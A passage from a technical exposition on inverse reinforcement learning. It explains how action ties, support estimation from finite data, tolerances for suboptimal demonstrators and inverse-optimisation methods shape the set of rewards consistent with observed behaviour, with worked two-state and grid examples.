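|---|---|---|---|
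| Row 1, column 1 | 4.01 | 3.99 | 0.02 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 3.02 | 2.99 | 0.03 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 2.99 | 2.98 | 0.01 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 2.03 | 2.01 | 0.02 |

All four ties are gone. The six paths now have different costs, from 3.99 to 4.04, and the only optimal path goes down twice and then right twice. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves a similar general result for agents that maximise average reward and can get from any state to any other. Adding smooth random noise to their rewards gives every state a unique optimal action with probability one.

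If each cell in the grid has its own unknown entry cost, exact ties in all four cells require four equations, which set equal costs for cells at the same distance from the start: the two cells one step away, the three cells two steps away, and the two cells three steps away. Mirror symmetry about the diagonal from start to goal would explain the ties in the first and last rows of the table above, because those cells lie on the diagonal, but not the other two ties. A uniform step cost would explain all four.

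Coincidence is a poor explanation for four such equations. If the entry costs were independent and uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, two given cells would agree to within 0.01 about one time in fifty. All four comparisons between neighbouring cells at the same distance would be that close about once in six million draws. A single simple rule is far more plausible, provided the agent optimises exactly, since a careless agent would also mix in all four cells for a reason unrelated to costs.

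### Giving the tie a prior weight

To learn from mixing that a tie exists, a learner has to start with a positive probability that it does. Let p be the prior probability of an exact tie in some state. If there is a tie, let m be the probability that the demonstrator mixes there, which is less than one because an indifferent agent may always pick the same action. If there is no tie, let q be the probability that it mixes anyway, perhaps through occasional slips. After the learner has established that the demonstrator mixes, Bayes' rule gives

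odds of a tie = p/(1 − p) × m/q.

If p is zero and q is positive, the odds of a tie stay at zero whatever the demonstrator does. If the learner assumes exact optimality, q is zero, which makes a tie certain for any positive p, however small. If both are zero, the model assigns probability zero to the observed behaviour, and the posterior is undefined.

For a less extreme example, suppose m = 0.5 and q = 0.1, so that mixing is five times as likely with a tie as without one. A learner with no reason to expect a tie might set p at 0.01, and would then put the probability of a tie at about 5% after seeing mixing. A learner who knows that the agent loses one unit of reward per step on a grid might set p at 0.9, and would end up at about 98%. Both learners see the same behaviour, and their conclusions differ only because of what they already knew about the task.

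To justify a large p, the learner needs to know how the payoffs arise. It may have read the rules of the game, or the reward that a designer wrote for a machine demonstrator. It may know that two controls have the same effect, or that a contract pays a flat fee per delivery whatever the route. Actions that only look similar to an observer don't justify a large p, because the observer may have missed a slope or a busy crossing, which is the kind of perturbation that broke the ties in the grid.

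In the two-state example, such knowledge would have to favour particular rewards on the three-dimensional slice. The reward of 1.5 for leaving X, with 1 for staying and 0 for moving back, is a poor candidate because it produces a tie only when the discount factor is exactly 0.5, and the task gives no reason for the payoff to match the discount factor. For the tie to hold at every discount factor, the three actions the demonstrator uses must have the same reward. One such reward gives 0 for staying at Y and 1 for everything else. With this reward, the demonstrator has no special liking for X and just avoids waiting at Y. An exact tie at X would be quite reasonable if there were an independent reason to think that only waiting at Y mattered.

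Without a reason of this kind, a near-tie is a better guess than an exact tie. Under the uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1, the value of staying at X twice differs from the value of the round trip to Y by less than 0.01 with probability about 1 in 150, and by less than 0.1 with probability about 1 in 15. An exact tie has probability zero. Time, effort and risk vary continuously, so two options that someone would call equally good usually differ slightly in value.

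Near-ties also give a demonstrator little reason to stop mixing. In the perturbed grid, an agent that still tosses a fair coin in all four cells averages a total of 4.015, against 3.99 for the best path. The difference is about 0.6%, and the effort of finding the best path could easily outweigh it.

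## Deciding which actions the demonstrator really uses

So far we have assumed that the learner knows which actions the demonstrator uses. In practice, the learner must infer them from a finite record. A forced tie depends on whether an action's probability is exactly zero, which is hard to tell from finite data because an action with a tiny probability is usually missing from the record, just as an action with zero probability is.

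### Two kinds of mistake

A learner can wrongly conclude that the demonstrator uses an action. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example means to move every time it is at Y, but once in several hundred visits it stays by accident, or someone transcribing the recording writes "stay" by mistake. If the learner treats that entry as a deliberate choice, it will infer that the demonstrator uses both actions in both states. Only shaping rewards are exactly consistent with that, so the learner will conclude that the demonstrator is indifferent between all policies, when in fact it avoids waiting at Y.

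A learner can also miss an action the demonstrator uses. In ten visits to X, the demonstrator will stay every time with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The policy then looks deterministic, so the learner replaces the equation for r(X, move) with an inequality.

A reward that makes several actions optimal also makes any subset of them optimal, so removing actions from the estimated support enlarges the feasible set. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal and the learner misses one of its actions, the feasible set is too large but still contains the demonstrator's reward. If the learner instead includes an action the demonstrator never uses, the set is too small, and it excludes the demonstrator's reward unless that action is also optimal under that reward.

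More data makes the first kind of mistake more likely and the second less likely. The table compares an action that the demonstrator uses 1% of the time with an unused action that appears 0.1% of the time because of slips or recording errors.

| Visits to the state | Chance of missing the real action | Chance of at least one false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 3% |
| 100 | 37% | 10% |
| 300 | 5% | 26% |
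| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 63% |
| 3,000 | practically zero | 95% |

With enough data, a learner that counts every recorded action as used will eventually find a tie wherever errors can happen.

### Smoothing makes everything tie

Statisticians often add a small amount to every count so that unobserved events don't get a probability of zero. If the demonstrator moved on all 100 recorded visits to Y, adding one to each count gives staying a probability of 1/102. This smoothing is usually harmless, but a consistent reward can penalise an action only if its probability is exactly zero, so smoothing the whole policy removes every penalty and leaves only shaping rewards. Adding a millionth to each count would have the same effect, as would using a neural network that produces its action probabilities with a softmax function, because softmax never returns an exact zero.

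States without data raise a similar problem. Metelli and colleagues use the raw action frequencies in observed states and give all actions equal probability in the others. Their strict definition of the feasible set covers every state, so it forces all actions in an unobserved state to have equal values.

Lazzati and colleagues show that such ties can spread to states missing from the data. They look for rewards that satisfy the strict definition whatever the demonstrator would do in states it never reaches, and wherever unrecorded actions might lead. Every action in an unrecorded state must then be optimal. If at least one state is missing from the data at every time step, the rewards that meet this requirement are almost constant. From the second step on, the demonstrator's actions earn the same amount in every state at a given step, and no other action earns more.

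### Nearly identical demonstrators, distant feasible sets

Metelli and colleagues measure how much a wrong support matters by the Hausdorff distance between feasible sets. Their task lasts H steps, and rewards range from −1 to 1. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any single entry. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other.

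Their theorem says that the distance between the true feasible set and the estimated one is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where

ρ = max of (H − h + 1) × ( |1{π_h(a | s) = 0} − 1{π̂_h(a | s) = 0}| + ‖p_h(· | s, a) − p̂_h(· | s, a)‖₁ ).

The maximum runs over all states, actions and time steps h. π_h and p_h are the true policy and transition probabilities at step h, and the hats mark estimates. The factor H − h + 1 is the number of steps that remain. The last term is the sum of the errors in the estimated transition probabilities. In a ten-step task, a total transition error of 0.01 gives a ρ of at most 0.1 and a bound of about 0.18.

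The policy affects the bound only through the two indicators of whether an action has probability zero. If the learner gets even one indicator wrong, ρ is at least 1 and so is the bound. A bound that large is useless because two feasible sets can never be more than 1 apart. Every feasible set contains the zero reward, and no reward in the allowed range is more than 1 away from it.

Metelli and colleagues construct two demonstrators whose feasible sets are as far apart as the bound allows. In their construction, the agent goes from a start state to a root state, then moves at random to one of many ordinary states. Every action there leads to the same final state, where the agent remains, so only the immediate rewards can make one action better than another.

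Suppose one demonstrator always plays an action a₀. A second does the same, except that in one ordinary state at one time step it plays another action, a∗, with a small probability π_min. Any reward consistent with the second demonstrator must give a₀ and a∗ the same value in that state and time step. A reward of 1 for a₀ and −1 for a∗ is consistent with the first. The closest tied reward gives 0 to both, which changes each entry by 1. The distance between the two demonstrators' feasible sets is therefore at least 1, however small π_min is.

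The same happens in the two-state example. If the demonstrator always stays at X and always moves at Y, a reward of 1 for staying at X and −1 for everything else is exactly consistent with its behavior. If it leaves X once in a thousand visits, staying and moving at X must have equal value, which requires 1.5·r(X, stay) to equal r(X, move) + 0.5·r(Y, move). With the reward above, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is −1.5. If each entry can change by at most t, the two sides can be equal only if t is at least 1, and at t = 1 the rewards for all three used actions become zero.

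### How many visits it takes

If the demonstrator takes an action with probability p, the chance that the action is absent from n independent visits is (1 − p)^n. To bring this below δ, the learner needs

n ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p)).

For a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once, δ is 0.05 and the number of visits needed is roughly 3/p. An action with a probability of 10%, like moving at X, takes 29 visits, a 1% action takes 299, and a 0.1% action takes 2,995.

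These visits must all be to one state, so collecting them can take many more steps than there are visits. In a long recording, the demonstrator spends only one step in eleven at Y, so checking for a 1% chance of staying there would take about 3,300 steps.

For a deterministic demonstrator, Lazzati and colleagues show that the number of recordings needed to identify its behaviour is of order log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − ρ_min)), where ρ_min is the smallest positive probability that the demonstrator is in a given state and takes a given action at a given step. This number doesn't depend on how accurately the learner wants to recover the reward. The same calculation applies to a mixed demonstrator. If one recording in twenty reaches some state, and the demonstrator takes an action there one time in ten, ρ_min is 0.005 and a 95% chance of seeing that action takes 598 recordings.

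Lazzati and Metelli find a similar dependence when they summarise the consistent rewards by their average, the centroid. For an exactly optimal demonstrator, estimating the centroid correctly is equivalent to identifying exactly which states and state-action pairs the demonstrator visits.

These counts cannot establish that an action's probability is zero. If the demonstrator visits a state 299 times without taking a particular action, the learner can be fairly confident that the action's probability there is below 1%, but an action with a probability of 0.01% would also almost always go unseen in that many visits.

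### Why the problem cannot be learned without an assumption

Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that each action's probability is either zero or at least π_min, a positive number that the learner knows. They prove that even then there are problems in which any reliable learner needs, on average, at least

S·log(1/δ) / (4·log(1/(1 − π_min)))

samples, where S is the number of states and δ is the allowed chance of error. Until the rare action appears, the two demonstrators in their construction produce identical records, so the learner has to keep sampling the special state. Because it doesn't know which state is special, it has to sample all of them. If the demonstrator's policy may also change from step to step, the bound is H/2 times as large.

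With 100 states and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7,500 samples for a π_min of 1% and about 75,000 for a π_min of 0.1%. The bound grows without limit as π_min approaches zero, and Metelli and colleagues conclude that the problem cannot be learned without the assumption. Their theorem holds even for a learner that knows all the transition probabilities, can query the demonstrator in any state, and only has to get within 1/2 of the correct feasible set.

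One response is to keep every reward that fits at least one policy consistent with the data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a model related to the softmax model, because small errors in the estimated frequencies can obscure a sparse or otherwise simple structure in the true reward.

Under exact optimality, if the learner kept every reward that fits at least one policy the data allow, it would only recover the feasible set for the actions it has already seen, because smaller supports have larger feasible sets. If it kept only the rewards that fit every policy the data allow, it would have to treat every action in every state as possibly used, and only shaping rewards would remain. The learner therefore needs either an assumption about rare actions or a less demanding measure of error.

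### Assuming a minimum probability

If the learner knows π_min, it can calculate how many times it needs to visit each state, then treat any action it hasn't seen after that many visits as unused. Metelli and colleagues give an algorithm that samples all states and actions equally and matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) uses the same approach when the optimal demonstrator plays a stochastic policy.

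Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, make the same assumption and call it well-posedness. A demonstrator is Δ-well-posed if every action it uses has a probability of at least Δ. They study learning from a fixed set of recordings, and the number of recordings they need for accuracy ε is of order

H⁴SC∗·log N/ε² + H²SC∗/(Δε),

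up to logarithmic factors. C∗ is larger when the recordings give poorer coverage of the policy used to measure the error, and log N reflects how many different rewards the learner has to get right. Only the second term depends on Δ, and it grows more slowly as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten steps, a Δ of 0.01 and an ε of 0.1, it is a tenth of the first. Identifying the support is then a small part of the total cost, partly because Zhao and colleagues weight errors by visits.

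The learner has to know Δ or π_min beforehand. Suppose it assumes that every used action has a probability of at least 10%, and stops after 29 visits. If the demonstrator actually uses an action 1% of the time, the learner will miss it about three times in four. The learner can detect this mistake only later, when an action it had ruled out appears, or when a long record contains an action far less often than the assumed minimum. For example, if the minimum is 10%, it is practically impossible for a used action to appear only three times in 1,000 visits, so either the assumption is wrong or the three moves were errors.

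Zhao and colleagues also consider a learner that is told, for each recorded action, whether the demonstrator ever uses that action in that state. This learner doesn't have to infer the support from frequencies, and it no longer needs the well-posedness assumption. With a human demonstrator, this could mean asking a driver whether they would ever take a particular turning. The method requires someone who is available to answer and does so accurately. If the driver says no but the recording shows them taking the turning, either the action was a slip or the answer is unreliable.

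### Ignoring rare actions

A learner can exclude stray entries by discarding any action whose frequency in a state falls below a threshold. A minimum probability doesn't exclude them, because a learner that counts every recorded action as used will still count the slips. Suppose that in a record of the two-state example, the demonstrator moves on 100 of 1,000 visits to X and stays on one of 101 visits to Y.

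| Cutoff | Actions counted as used | Exactly consistent rewards |
|---|---|---|
| none | both at X, both at Y | shaping rewards only |
| 5% | both at X, move at Y | one tie, at X |
| 15% | stay at X, move at Y | no ties |

A threshold works if the demonstrator's real choices are much more frequent than its errors and the record is long enough to tell them apart. With 100 visits and a 5% cutoff, an action the demonstrator really chooses 10% of the time has about a 2% chance of falling below the cutoff, and an error with a 1% rate has about a 0.3% chance of reaching it. With 20 visits, a single occurrence reaches the cutoff, and the two risks rise to 12% and 18%.

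A cutoff also makes the learner discard real choices that are rare. A security guard may deliberately check a certain door on one round in a hundred, and no cutoff can separate this from an equally frequent slip. But discarding a real action is less harmful than keeping a slip, because the learner's feasible set still contains the reward of an exactly optimal demonstrator.

The learner can check whether a threshold is failing by varying it. In the table, any threshold between 1% and 10% gives the same single tie, which is somewhat reassuring. If the frequencies in a larger problem were spread evenly from 0.1% to 20%, the number of ties would keep changing with the threshold, and the learner would have no good reason to prefer one threshold to another.

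### Weighting errors by visits

The Hausdorff distance of Metelli and colleagues counts an error in full even if the demonstrator almost never takes the action concerned. Zhao and colleagues instead compare the values that a policy obtains under two rewards, averaged over the states that the policy visits. When they use the demonstrator's own policy, they no longer need the well-posedness assumption, even if the learner knows only how often the demonstrator was seen taking each action. In the part of their bound that grows with 1/ε, a term with the number of actions replaces the term with 1/Δ.

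Rare actions stop being a problem because the error from missing an action counts only in proportion to p, the probability that the demonstrator takes it. After n visits to a state, the learner has missed the action with probability (1 − p)^n. It will almost certainly have seen any action with a large p, so the ones it misses are likely to matter little. The product p(1 − p)^n is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), and for 100 visits it never exceeds 0.4%, so the learner doesn't need to know p for this bound to hold.

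In the two-state example, suppose again that the demonstrator leaves X once in a thousand visits, and that the learner misses this and accepts a reward of 1 for staying at X and −1 for everything else. Leaving X then has a gap of 3. This action accounts for about 0.00075 of discounted time, so the visit-weighted error is roughly 0.002. The Hausdorff distance between the two feasible sets is 1.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, build a similar weighting into the estimation itself. Their linear program multiplies each reward by the estimated occupancy of its state-action pair, so the learner doesn't need a list of the pairs the demonstrator never uses. A pair that doesn't appear in the data gets a reward of zero by default. The program places no real constraint on such pairs, so an unseen action can look like the best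 choice if the recorded actions have negative rewards.

With weighting, the reward may be badly wrong wherever the demonstrator seldom goes. A policy that often leaves X would incur the mistaken penalty of 3. When Zhao and colleagues require accuracy for every policy, and the learner again has only frequencies, they need the well-posedness assumption again. Lazzati and colleagues use a distance that weights reward errors by how often the recorded behaviour visits each pair, and show that converting it into a worst-case distance can multiply the error by 1/ρ_min, where ρ_min now refers to the rarest pair in that behaviour.

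Kim, Zhang and colleagues face the same limit. They guarantee that the demonstrator is nearly optimal compared with policies that use each recorded pair at most B times as much as it does. To cover every policy, B must be at least one over the demonstrator's smallest positive occupancy. This minimum is 14 if the demonstrator leaves X on a tenth of its visits, and about 1,330 if it leaves once in a thousand. The main error term in their bound is proportional to B divided by the square root of the number of recordings, so the second case would need about 9,000 times as many recordings to keep that term the same size.

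The failure of a weighted measure therefore shows up when someone uses the reward in conditions that differ from those of the recorded demonstrations. An agent trained on that reward may do well in the original environment but behave strangely after a change that makes a rare action common, such as a blocked road that forces drivers onto a route they seldom took.

Weighting also doesn't settle whether a rare action ties in value with the common ones. It only ensures that a wrong answer does little harm in the states the demonstrator usually visits. A learner can apply the same reasoning to stray actions by allowing the demonstrator a small loss of return.

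## Allowing the demonstrator to be slightly suboptimal

If the demonstrator is assumed to be exactly optimal, it can't lose any return, so leaving X once in a thousand visits forces the same tie as leaving it every other visit. A learner can relax this assumption by accepting every reward under which the demonstrator's return is at most ε below optimal. This replaces the tie with a limit on how much worse each action the demonstrator uses can be than the best action.

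### From a tie to a limit on the gap

The demonstrator's loss is the sum of d(s, a) × gap(s, a) over all state-action pairs. No term is negative, so if the sum is at most ε, each term is too, and

gap(s, a) ≤ ε / d(s, a).

With ε = 0 this is the forced tie again.

If ε is 0.05 in the example, the demonstrator may lose up to 0.1 in ordinary discounted reward, because returns carry the factor 1 − γ. The demonstrator spends 1/14 of its time moving at X and 9/14 staying there, so moving may have a gap of up to 0.7 and staying a gap of at most 0.078. If staying at X gives a reward of 1 and both actions at Y give 0, the reward for leaving X can be anything from 0.8 to about 1.62, whereas exact optimality required 1.5. The simple guess that every step at X gives a reward of 1 is therefore a candidate again.

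The frequencies, which made no difference under exact optimality, now set the limits:

| Probability of moving at X | Largest gap for moving | Largest gap for staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 66.7 | 0.067 |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 0.068 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.97 |

If the demonstrator splits its choices evenly, the two actions must have nearly equal values. If it leaves X only once in a hundred visits, the learner can infer almost nothing about how bad leaving is. The gap in value between the actions is then limited to 6.7, which rules nothing out if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no gap can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 2. At this tolerance, leaving X constrains the reward only when the demonstrator does it on more than about 3.4% of its visits. The tolerance also makes stray entries in the record harmless, because an action that takes up a thousandth of discounted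 time can have a gap of up to 50.

The tolerance limits the total loss across all actions, which matters in large problems. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and a demonstrator divides its time equally among 100 cells and between two actions in each. Every state-action pair then has an occupancy of 0.005, so its gap can be at most 10. The worse action could have a gap of 0.1 in every cell, or a gap of 10 in one cell and zero in the rest. Both give a total loss of 0.05, so a small tolerance keeps the average gap small without guaranteeing a near-tie in any particular state.

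*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* contains a stricter form of the limit. The learner there observes one optimal demonstrator and several suboptimal ones, and knows an upper bound ξ on each suboptimal demonstrator's loss from any starting state. Suppose an optimal demonstrator always stays at X, and the demonstrator that leaves X on a tenth of its visits loses at most 0.1 of ordinary discounted reward from either state. The gap for leaving X is then at most 0.525. This is tighter than 0.7 because an agent that starts at X has more chances to leave than one that starts in a random state. Learning these limits takes more samples as the suboptimal demonstrators' actions become rarer.

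A positive tolerance also removes the objection that exact ties have probability zero. Rewards close enough to a constant give every policy nearly the same return, so these rewards are all acceptable. The set of acceptable rewards therefore has full dimension, and a prior with positive density everywhere gives it positive probability.

### The scale of the reward

A tolerance of 0.05 is meaningful only if the learner fixes the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the loss by ten without changing any preferences. If each step at X gives a reward of 1, the demonstrator loses 1/28, or about 0.036, which is within the tolerance, so the reward function fits. If each step gives 10, the loss is about 0.36 and the reward function no longer fits.

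Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues use non-negative rewards that sum to one, and note that a different scale would need a different tolerance ε. On their scale, a reward spread over many state-action pairs has very small entries. Every policy earns between zero and the largest entry, so any reward with no entry above ε fits every possible demonstrator. With 2,000 pairs, the average entry is 0.0005, and an ε of 0.1 excludes only rewards that put a lot of weight on a few pairs.

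Dividing the loss by the best possible return removes the unit but makes the result depend on the baseline of the rewards. In the example, the loss of 1/28 is 4.8% of the best return, 3/4. Adding 10 to every reward cuts this to 0.3%, although it changes no preference. It is better to divide by the difference between the best and worst policies' returns. That difference is 1/2 here, so the demonstrator loses about 7% of it. If the reward is constant, the difference is zero and the share is undefined.

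### Interior points in inverse optimisation

Researchers in inverse optimisation faced a similar problem with single decisions. Suppose someone picks a point in a full-dimensional polytope to minimise a linear cost, and the observed point lies strictly inside. A small step in the direction opposite to any non-zero cost vector would lower the cost, so the point is exactly optimal only if the cost vector is zero. Chan, Lee and Terekhov's *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of fit* excludes the zero vector by making the absolute values of the costs sum to one. The exact problem then has no solution for an interior point, however close it is to the boundary.

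They look instead for the cost vector with the smallest error. One measure of error is the duality gap, the cost of the observed decision minus the lowest possible cost, which corresponds to the demonstrator's loss. Another is the distance the decision would have to move to become optimal. For both measures the best cost vector is perpendicular to one of the polytope's sides, so the learner only has to compare the errors for each side. Goodness of fit is

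ρ = 1 − (smallest error) / (average error over all sides).

Like R² in regression, ρ lies between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. The choice of error measure can change the inferred objective. In Chan, Lee and Terekhov's worked example, minimizing the absolute duality gap gives a different side, and so a different objective, than minimizing the gap relative to the optimal cost.

Their method needs an adjustment for decision processes. The flow equations give the occupancy polytope a lower dimension than the space containing it, so every shaping reward makes all policies optimal, just as a zero cost vector does. Fixing the reward's size doesn't exclude shaping rewards. We can still compare the four sides of the example's quadrilateral by testing four rewards, each equal to −1 for one state-action pair and 0 for the others. The demonstrator's loss under each reward is its occupancy of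 the penalised pair. The loss is smallest when the reward penalises the least-used pair, and ρ is one minus four times that pair's occupancy.

The usual demonstrator never stays at Y, so the selected reward fits it perfectly and penalises only staying at Y. The tie at X remains because the demonstrator's occupancy measure lies on an edge rather than in the interior. If the demonstrator also stayed on a tenth of its visits to Y, its occupancy measure would be (0.63, 0.07, 0.03, 0.27), and the same reward would fit with a loss of 0.03 and a ρ of 0.88. An agent that tosses a fair coin in both states spends a quarter of its time on each state-action pair. Its ρ is zero, the worst possible score, even though indifference would fully explain its behaviour.

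Chan, Lee and Terekhov regard such a point as a misfit because they want an objective that can reproduce decisions, and a zero cost vector gives no reason to choose one decision over another. They expect interior points to arise from noise, or from a model simpler than the process that generated the data. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (Babier, Chan and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to many decisions and applies it to radiotherapy for head-and-neck cancer. Clinicians there pursue the same goals but weigh them slightly differently, so their plans vary even though they clearly care which treatment a patient gets.

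That judgement rests on knowledge of clinicians, though, not on the geometry. An agent crossing a grid with equal step costs really is indifferent between shortest paths, so calling its mixture a misfit would be as much an assumption as calling the clinicians indifferent.

A single best-fitting objective can also be unstable. In *Quantile Inverse Optimization*, Shahmoradi and Lee (2019) place four observations near one corner of a square. Slightly shifting two of them, or adding one outlier, rotates the fitted cost vector by 90 degrees. This is a reason to keep all the rewards that fit within a tolerance and watch how that set changes.

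### Linear programs with a tolerance

Allowing a loss keeps the problem linear. In the dual test for consistency, the upper bound that v places on returns may now exceed the demonstrator's return by up to ε:

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s)v(s) − r·d_E ≤ ε.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues use a version of this with an occupancy measure estimated from N recordings. They give two reasons for relaxing the duality gap, by an amount they call ε_g. Sampling errors can make the true reward fail an exact test, and they also want rewards under which the demonstrator is only nearly optimal. They prove that, with high probability, the demonstrator's loss under any reward in their set is at most ε_g plus an error of order √(|S||A|/N), for recordings that are long enough. (The comparison covers only policies that don't rely too heavily on pairs the demonstrator seldom uses.)

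This error falls below 1/28 after about 3,100 recordings, ignoring constants and using the example's four state-action pairs. With fewer recordings, the guarantee is too loose to distinguish the simple guess from an exact tie. Short recordings add an error of at least 2γ^H, where H is their length. The experiments of Kim, Zhang and colleagues use 20 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, which makes this term about 0.7, when the loss can be at most 2. The bound is therefore of little use at that length, even if the method works well in practice.

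Those experiments have ten states and two nearly tied actions, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 in every state. Over 200 runs for each sample size, the linear program generally came closer to the truly optimal behaviour than a maximum-likelihood method did, and a tolerance of 0.001/√N worked better than 0.01/√N. But Kim, Zhang and colleagues warn that too strict a tolerance can leave only trivial solutions. The zero reward, for example, fits even at ε_g = 0.

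Junca and Leiva don't set a fixed tolerance. They start from a prior guess ĉ at the cost vector and minimise

α‖c − ĉ‖² + (the demonstrator's loss under c).

The weight α expresses trust in the guess relative to trust in the demonstrator. The paper treats a demonstrator away from the corners of the polytope as suboptimal, and its method looks for a nearby corner that explains the demonstrator better. The paper states that the exact problem has no solution for a suboptimal demonstrator, but this is true only if trivial costs, such as zero, are excluded.

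In the two-state example, if the prior guess is a reward of 1 for each step at X and the size of rewards is not limited, the guess gives a gap of 0.5 for leaving X. The minimisation reduces this gap to 0.5 − 1/(8α) if α is above 1/4, and to exactly zero if α is 1/4 or less. With α = 1 the gap is 0.375. With α = 0.2 the method returns an exact tie, with rewards of about 0.79 for staying at X, 1.14 for leaving and 0.07 for moving back. A method designed for suboptimal demonstrators can therefore return an exact tie simply because the learner gave the prior guess too little weight.

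Junca and Leiva test the method on a shop that holds up to 15 units of stock. The true costs are 3 per unit ordered and 0.5 per unit held, and the selling price is 15. Their demonstrator acts as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, so it keeps too little stock. Starting from a guess of (4, 2, 14) for the ordering cost, holding cost and price, with α = 0.1, the method recovers (3.4, 2.3, 14.1). The resulting policy matches the optimal one at all but the five highest stock levels. The recovered holding cost is further from the truth than the guess was, so a good policy here is weak evidence that the individual cost estimates are accurate.

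They also insist that the guess come from outside the demonstrations, for example from market prices. A guess fitted to the same behaviour would already agree with the demonstrator and could not correct it. They leave open how to choose α.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues allow any number of demonstrators, each with its own tolerance, and keep the rewards that satisfy all the limits. No demonstrator has to be optimal. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards, as long as its tolerance is not too strict for the true reward. They prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator's tolerance is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators used and α is now the share of time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. In the two-state example, n is 3, so a new demonstrator that spends 30% of its time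 waiting at Y will shrink the set if its tolerance is below 0.1.

The method's test environment is a 20×20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 one-way portals. An agent starts in a random cell and can move in four directions or enter a portal. A demonstrator that doesn't know about a portal acts as if it weren't there. In the first case, demonstrator k knows the first k portals, so the twentieth demonstrator is optimal. In the second, each demonstrator knows a single, different portal. The learner receives 100 recordings of 40 steps from each demonstrator, and the discount factor is 0.95.

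The comparison method, maximum entropy, assumes that demonstrators choose better behaviour more often but not always. The score is the loss of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower scores are better.

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Tolerance | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
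| One portal each | Tolerance | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The result is more impressive when each demonstrator knows only one portal. Every demonstrator performs poorly, but together they cover all the portals, and the tolerance method combines what they know. Maximum entropy barely improves because it fits one reward to the pooled behaviour, in which most demonstrators leave most portals unused.

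However, the experimenters supplied ε, setting it to 0.1 for every demonstrator, from those who knew one portal to the one who knew all twenty. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a learner could discover how suboptimal a demonstrator is. A constant reward would also get a perfect score of zero, and the method avoids constant rewards only through a separate rule for choosing one reward from the set.

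In a second experiment, five demonstrators each know how to use one arithmetic tool, and a small language model learns from their examples to score answers. It then has to rank a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name, a test on which a constant reward would score only 50%. With the tolerance again set to 0.1, the tolerance method succeeds 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averages 32.3%.

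Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that maximum entropy can fail badly where their own method succeeds. Consider one state with two actions, where the first is better. One good demonstrator nearly always takes the first action and has a very small tolerance. Many bad demonstrators always take the second and have a tolerance of 1. Rewards are non-negative and sum to one, so no loss can exceed 1. The bad demonstrators therefore impose no limit, and the result depends only on the good one. Maximum entropy adds up the evidence from all the demonstrators, so the evidence from enough bad ones outweighs that from the good one. They give a similar example for methods that learn from rankings.

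This proof depends on giving the bad demonstrators a fixed, positive weight. A maximum-entropy learner that treated their choices as pure noise would ignore them, so the example would not apply to it. The advantage of the tolerance method is that it automatically gives no influence to a demonstrator with a loose enough limit.

### Why tolerance alone cannot settle a tie

One objection to allowing a tolerance is that it leaves open whether the actions are tied. With ε = 0.05, leaving X may be 0.7 worse than staying, equally good, or slightly better. Every reward consistent with an exactly optimal demonstrator still fits, and so does every constant reward. Adding demonstrators doesn't change this if the learner knows only an upper limit on each one's loss.

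A rule for selecting one reward doesn't supply the missing evidence either. In both papers, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the difference in return between the demonstrators and a poor baseline, such as a policy that takes all actions equally often. This excludes constant rewards whenever another reward in the set gives the demonstrators a higher return than the baseline. In the two-state example, with non-negative rewards that sum to one, the rule puts 0.25 + 7ε on staying at X and the rest on moving back from Y. The gap for leaving X is then 14ε, until it reaches its maximum of 1.5, so the learner's choice of tolerance determines the result. Setting ε to zero gives a tie, and setting it to 0.05 gives a gap of 0.7.

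Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also propose requiring a minimum margin for actions that no demonstrator uses. In the example, with ε = 0.05, any margin above about 0.067 rules out constant rewards. But like any margin on unused actions, this requirement does not change the comparison at X.

Extra demonstrators can help with that comparison if they use the rare action often. Suppose a second demonstrator always leaves X and loses at most 0.05. It spends half its time on that action, so the largest possible gap for leaving falls from 0.7 to 0.1. The gap for staying is already at most 0.078, so the two actions must be nearly equal in value. The learner can rely on this conclusion if it has good reason to believe that the second demonstrator is that competent.

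Ruling out the tie requires knowing that one demonstrator does better than another by at least some amount. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues show how to add such comparisons as linear constraints. If an agent that always stays at X is known to earn at least 0.1 more than one that always leaves, the gap for leaving must be at least 0.2. This rules out both an exact tie and a constant reward.

### Choosing and varying the tolerance

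If the tolerance is unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with a mild value and lowering it gradually, while checking how well the reward performs on separate data and whether the constraints become hard to satisfy. With one demonstrator, the second check gives no stopping point, because constant rewards satisfy the constraints even at ε = 0. The first check can help someone who wants a useful policy, but a reward can produce good behaviour even if it is wrong about whether two actions have equal value.

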